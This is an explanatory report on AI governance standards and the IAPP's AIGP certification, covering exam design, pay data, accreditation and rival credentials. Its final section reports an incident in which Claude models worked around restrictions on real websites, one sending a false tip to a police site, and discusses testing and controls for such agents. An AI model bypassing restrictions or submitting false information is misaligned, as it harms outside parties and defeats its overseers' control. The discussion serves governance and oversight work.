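- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability.

Five further recommendations tell governments to invest in research, support shared data and infrastructure, create suitable rules, prepare workers and cooperate internationally.

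Under the transparency principle, applicants should know about the ranking tool and be able to challenge a result that harms them. Accountability means that someone can trace how the tool reached that result. The principles set no threshold for bias, period for keeping logs or deadline, so the retailer could not check its compliance against them as it could with Article 26.

The OECD updated the principles in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. The new text calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. It also covers misinformation, environmental sustainability, and cooperation between companies and their suppliers on managing risk. This last addition gives the retailer a reason to ask the vendor for test results before signing.

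The OECD principles have probably had the most influence through their definition of an AI system. The 2019 version referred to "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the OECD changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives" and described a system that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI use almost the same words. NIST had earlier adapted its definition from the 2019 version.

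The word "infers" affects which hiring tools the AI Act covers. A program that only applies handwritten rules, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence, would generally fall outside the definition. The retailer's tool falls within it because it learned how to score people from past examples.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to pursue its aims for AI and correct its shortcomings. The organisation must define which activities the system covers, secure top management's commitment, assess risks and impacts, train staff, audit itself, and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality and suppliers. The organisation must state which controls it uses and justify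 leaving out the rest.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms so that vendors, customers and auditors can mean the same thing by them. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessments.

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. An organisation that wants a certificate hires an independent certification body, preferably one that a national accreditation body has approved. The auditors first review the organisation's documents and check that it is ready. They then visit, interview staff and examine records to see whether people follow the processes. The organisation must correct any serious failings before it receives the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year and a full one at the end.

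If the vendor shows the retailer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the retailer should first check that its scope includes the hiring software, since the certificate may cover a different product line or office. Even if it does, the auditors examined how the vendor manages AI, not whether the ranking is accurate or fair. The certificate also does not create a legal presumption that the tool complies with the AI Act. Only European harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal can do that, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them.

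ISO/IEC 42001 certification is for organisations, whereas the AIGP is for individuals. An organisation could pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit without employing any AIGP holders, and employing them would not guarantee a pass. The standard requires an organisation to decide what competence its staff need and to keep evidence that they have it, but it lets the organisation choose the evidence and does not name the AIGP or any other personal certification.

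## How many people hold the AIGP, and does it show that they can manage AI risk?

The IAPP does not publish the number of AIGP holders, but estimates from secondary sources put it at around 4,000. Passing the exam is good evidence that a person knows the vocabulary, main laws and standard steps of AI governance. It is much weaker evidence that they can manage the risks of a real system, because candidates need no experience and do no practical work in the exam.

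### How many people hold it

The IAPP has disclosed more about training than about exam passes. When it announced the exam in March 2024, more than 4,000 people had signed up for the course. It later sold its 10,000th course, which Casovan, Brown and Ibeji marked with an online discussion in *AI governance professionals*. These figures don't show how many people hold the AIGP, because some buyers fail the exam or never sit it, and other candidates pass without taking the course.

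The IAPP's overall totals do not help much in estimating the number of AIGP holders either. According to the IAPP, more than 41,000 people hold at least one of its certifications. White reports in *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* that the association has granted over 100,000 certifications in all, but gives no separate figure for the AIGP.

The news site AlgeriaTech put the number of AIGP holders at fewer than 4,000 in 2026, citing a 2025 IAPP report. Tech Jacks Solutions' *IAPP AIGP Certification* guide gave "about 4,000" in February 2026, with no source. If the number dates from early 2025, when the exam was a year old, the total is probably higher now. Someone may also have confused holders with the 4,000 people who signed up for training in 2024.

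The IAPP has never published a pass rate for any of its certifications, according to the exam-preparation site AIGP Test. The site estimates that 45–55% of candidates pass the AIGP on their first attempt, based on unspecified "community data". Tech Jacks Solutions displays a pass rate of 94% without explaining which candidates it covers. Employers therefore cannot tell whether about half of candidates fail the exam or hardly any do.

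### Pay and demand

In March and April 2025 the IAPP surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries about their pay. Kanthasamy and Jones (2025), in *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, reported these medians:

| Field of work | Median pay (USD) |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | 123,000 |
| AI governance only | 151,800 |
| Both | 169,700 |

The medians cover everyone in each field, certified or not. Tech Jacks Solutions wrongly presents the USD 151,800 figure as the median for AIGP holders.

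AIGP holders earned 26% more than people with no certifications, according to an infographic for the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025). The infographic does not give the number of holders in the sample. The comparison group must have been fairly small, at most about 370 people, because at least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certification.

Holders may also differ from other respondents in ways that affect pay. Location is one example, since median base pay was USD 190,000 in North America and USD 112,000 in Europe. Suppose everyone earned the median for their region, half of the holders worked in North America and half in Europe, and only a tenth of the uncertified group worked in North America. Average pay would then be:

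- holders: 0.5 × 190,000 + 0.5 × 112,000 = USD 151,000
- uncertified: 0.1 × 190,000 + 0.9 × 112,000 = USD 119,800

In this example, the gap is 26% even though the certification has no effect on anyone's pay. The real groups probably differ less in location than those in the example, but they may also differ in seniority, industry and other qualifications. Kanthasamy and Jones caution that the results do not necessarily prove cause and effect.

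There is clearer evidence of demand for AI governance work than for the certificate. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, written with the software company Credo AI, drew on a survey of more than 670 people in spring 2024. Of the organisations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance. According to the IAPP's summary of the results, 98% expected to need more staff for it, but only 8% were recruiting. Many companies first give the work to existing employees, so an AIGP may help people take on new duties more often than find a new job.

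Thirty-one percent of respondents said a shortage of qualified AI professionals made AI governance difficult, but only 13% named a lack of professional training or certification. The recruitment firm Barclay Simpson (2026) found that 95% of the employers it surveyed had at least some difficulty finding skilled privacy staff. Recruiters benefit from reports of a skills shortage, although Barclay Simpson also reported a subdued job market in the same survey.

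### What the exam can test

The IAPP's claims about what the certification shows vary in strength. Its 2026 study guide refers to "a fundamental understanding of AI governance", which a multiple-choice exam can reasonably test. The IAPP also claims there that the AIGP demonstrates an ability to deploy AI safely. The launch handbook went further and described the exam as a test of "professional competence and experience", but the exam cannot test experience, since candidates need none to take it.

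There is still a good case that passing the exam shows something useful. When the training came out in 2023, the IAPP's president, Hughes, argued that the field needed a common body of knowledge and a shared language. The 2024 survey supports his argument. The two most common difficulties, each named by 49% of respondents, were a poor understanding of AI technology and of the organisation's obligations. A lawyer who has learned what data drift is, or an engineer who has learned what a deployer must do, can at least understand what the other is talking about.

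The exam is also more credible because practitioners write the questions and the IAPP develops the exam separately from the course. Renewal keeps holders in touch with the subject but does not normally retest them.

The IAPP uses Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning goals that teachers have used since the 1950s, to indicate how demanding its questions are. The levels in the revised version, from lowest to highest, are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The verb at the start of each performance indicator, such as "identify" or "evaluate", corresponds to a level. Some indicators begin with "create and implement", which corresponds to the highest level.

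Most of the sample questions in the IAPP study guide test recall more than application. In one, the candidate has to identify what makes an AI system explainable, which is that people can understand its input, output and functioning. In another, the candidate has to identify the main purpose of an impact assessment, which is to understand a system's potential benefits and harms. Someone who has read a glossary could answer both. A third question, on which metrics to track in a deployed model, requires the candidate to apply knowledge to a stage of the AI life cycle.

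Three sample questions are too few to judge the exam by, and the real exam includes case studies. Multiple-choice questions can test judgement if the scenario is good, which is why medical licensing exams also use them. But choosing the best of four policies is different from writing one, because someone writing a policy has to notice what is missing without being shown the right answer.

A candidate can also pass despite a serious weakness, because no domain has its own pass mark. Suppose the cut score is 60 out of 85, and each domain has the midpoint of its question range. A privacy lawyer who correctly answers all 21 questions on law and 17 of the 18 on foundations needs only 22 of the remaining 46. That lawyer could pass after missing more than half of the questions on AI development and deployment.

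### Signalling

Another view is that the certificate is mainly evidence to employers of traits its holder already had, such as diligence or general ability. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his basic example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2, but employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive, and each unit of it costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker ½.

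Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*, and a more productive one with 2 − *y*/2. Either would get 1 without it. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers gain by studying. Employers are then right to pay educated workers more, even though those workers learned nothing useful.

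A certification works as a signal of ability when it costs weaker candidates too much to earn. The AIGP probably doesn't meet that condition. For example, two nonmembers might each earn USD 120,000 a year, or about USD 60 an hour. The stronger candidate studies for the recommended minimum of 30 hours and passes the first time. The weaker one studies for 100 hours and needs three attempts, paying the launch price of USD 625 for each retake.

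| | Stronger candidate | Weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Study time | USD 1,800 | USD 6,000 |
| Exam fees | USD 799 | USD 2,049 |
| Total | USD 2,599 | USD 8,049 |

If the certificate caused a 26% rise in pay, it would be worth USD 31,200 a year to a strong or a weak candidate, so the cost would deter neither. The AIGP could then separate strong candidates from weak ones only if many weak candidates never passed, and outsiders cannot check that without a pass rate. It is better evidence of interest in the subject, particularly when candidates pay for the exam themselves and study in their own time.

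The AIGP can serve as a signal and still involve learning, since most people who study a subject for 30 hours learn something about it. There appears to be no public study of how well the AIGP result predicts later job performance. The closest evidence comes from accounting. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022), John Barrios studied a rule that raised the amount of university study US accountants needed for a licence. Fewer people entered the profession, but those who qualified under the rule did no better on his measures of quality, which included their later careers. Because the study concerns extra education rather than an exam, it is only a reason not to assume that a harder route produces better professionals.

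The IAPP has the data to investigate both effects. Candidates who score 296 know almost as much as those who score 300, but only those who score 300 pass. If their pay later rose faster, the certificate itself would be the likely cause. To test competence, the IAPP could ask independent experts who haven't seen the exam scores to grade impact assessments that candidates wrote at work, then check whether higher scorers wrote better ones.

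### Critics, defenders and sellers

The most detailed public criticism is by Donna Gallaher, a cybersecurity executive who failed the exam twice after earning two of the IAPP's privacy certifications. In *Why I Failed the AIGP Exam*, Gallaher argued that the exam rewards "utopian" answers. In a scenario from Gallaher's preparation, tests show that an AI system is biased against a demographic group, but the bias is within the project's accepted limits. The approved answer was to form a committee of stakeholders to reassess the model before going ahead. Gallaher thinks a real company would launch the system while investigating the bias.

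Whether the approved answer is unrealistic depends on how large the bias is and who set the limits. A company's own acceptance criteria are no defence if the product breaks discrimination law, so reopening them may be sensible. Gallaher's point that delay also has drawbacks is stronger, and an exam that always rewarded more review would lead people to ignore them.

Gallaher also wants the AIGP to teach Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that estimates how often a loss will occur and how large it will be. For example, a 5% yearly chance of losing USD 2 million is an expected loss of USD 100,000 a year. A board can compare that sum with the price of a safeguard, which is hard to do with a risk rated only red or yellow. But there may be no good basis for estimating the probability of a new kind of AI failure, and the expected loss may leave out harm to people who never sue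 the company. Gallaher co-chairs a local chapter of the institute that promotes FAIR, so she has an interest in its adoption.

Another complaint is that candidates cannot see which questions they got wrong. The IAPP withholds these questions to keep them from circulating, though it accepts appeals. Withholding them is normal for a secure exam, but it prevents outside experts from checking whether the approved answers are right.

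Several of the AIGP's defenders have something to sell. Jeff Porch is a vice president at Training Camp, which runs AIGP boot camps. In *Is the IAPP AIGP Certification Worth It in 2026?*, he argues that the exam is well constructed and tests skills employers want. He also advises people to get the certificate soon, while few others have it. That advice concerns the certificate's value as a signal, since a holder's skill at managing risk does not decline when more people pass. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, published Nkechi Agugoesi's *The Essential AIGP Certification Study Guide for Privacy Teams*, which makes the more modest claim that the AIGP provides a foundation for keeping up with a fast-changing field.

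The IAPP sells the exam, the training and the textbook, so it gains from a growing number of candidates. At the current member price of USD 995, 10,000 online courses would bring in almost USD 10 million, though discounts and other course formats make the real sum uncertain. The IAPP also has a reputation to protect, and an exam that everyone passed would soon lose its value. Keeping teachers away from the exam questions addresses one conflict of interest, but the IAPP still decides what the profession needs to know and how well a candidate must know it.

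### Accreditation

An outside accreditor could provide some reassurance. ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people, covers matters such as fair exams, appeals and the separation of certification from training. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) checks certification programmes against this standard.

The AIGP is not accredited under this standard. The IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* page lists four credentials: the CIPM, the CIPT, and the European and US versions of the CIPP. Its *Certification* page had the same list in September 2026. The IAPP's FAQs can give the wrong impression because they refer to the accreditation of its certifications in general. The *Certified AI Governance Professional* page from QA, an official IAPP training partner, even calls the AIGP "the world's first accredited AI governance credential".

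Porch attributes the AIGP's lack of accreditation to the programme's age, and it does not mean that the AIGP failed a review. The IAPP's digital badge page says that its Canadian and Asian privacy certifications have too few candidates to supply the necessary test data, and the AIGP may have had a similar problem at first. Age is now a weaker explanation, because ANAB has since accredited personal certifications in ISO/IEC 42001 from another organisation, TRECCERT. Accreditation would show that the IAPP runs the AIGP exam properly, but not that holders do their jobs well.

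### One exam for eight kinds of work

The IAPP's own research makes it harder to treat the AIGP as proof of competence in AI governance as a whole. The skills framework that Casovan introduced in September 2026 divides the field into eight types of work: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Her team drew on the IAPP's surveys from 2023 to 2026 and on job descriptions collected between January and July 2026. It also used research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and others on AI assurance, which is the work of checking whether AI systems meet their requirements.

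A lawyer who interprets the EU AI Act and a tester who probes a model for bias need different skills, and one exam cannot test either set in depth. The AIGP is better suited to testing the knowledge they share. Casovan hopes to match the roles to training or an outside skills standard in future versions of the framework, but thinks the job market must mature first.

Other organisations offer narrower credentials. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, has separate ones in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk. Maundrill (2026), in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, reported that ISACA plans to add an AI governance certification in early 2027 and is already taking applications for the trial version. This certification will probably be the AIGP's most direct competitor. CompTIA, which certifies IT workers, launched an AI security exam called SecAI+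 in February 2026, according to Korinchak (2026), in *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role*.

ISACA's audit credential also has a stricter entry requirement. Candidates must already hold an active qualification such as Certified Information Systems Auditor or Certified Public Accountant, according to Training Camp. These qualifications usually require work experience, so the ISACA credential provides some evidence of practice that the AIGP doesn't. But the requirement excludes capable people from other backgrounds, including many of the engineers and social scientists the IAPP wants to attract. Experience in auditing ordinary software also may not prepare someone to audit a system that chooses its own steps.

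### A test case: Claude on real websites

A recent incident shows where the syllabus would help and where it would not. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government agencies' sites, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

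In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. As Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

An insurer might want a similar AI agent to collect information from public websites. An AIGP holder on its staff should know to ask for an impact assessment that includes outsiders, such as the owners of those sites. The holder should also know that the insurer needs monitoring, an incident plan and a way to switch the agent off. The table compares the relevant parts of the body of knowledge with the skills the insurer would need in practice.

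| Task | Relevant part of the syllabus | Skill the exam leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the agent may do | Impact assessment; agentic systems | Setting permissions that let it read pages but not submit forms |
| Test it before use | Red teaming and security testing | Designing a test that tempts the agent to work around a restriction |
| Watch it at work | Continuous monitoring | Finding one false submission among thousands of logged actions |
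| Stop it | Controls to deactivate a model | Cutting off access quickly when a business team objects |
| Deal with the consequences | Incident handling and external communication | Working out who was affected and telling them promptly |

Engineers would do some of this work, such as configuring the agent's network access, but a governance professional must be able to tell whether their answer is good enough. If the engineers say they have instructed the agent not to submit forms, the governance professional should ask what happens when it ignores the instruction. A technical block on submissions would be safer. An exam question could test this point, but the published indicators do not mention agents that work around restrictions, so a candidate could pass without having considered it.
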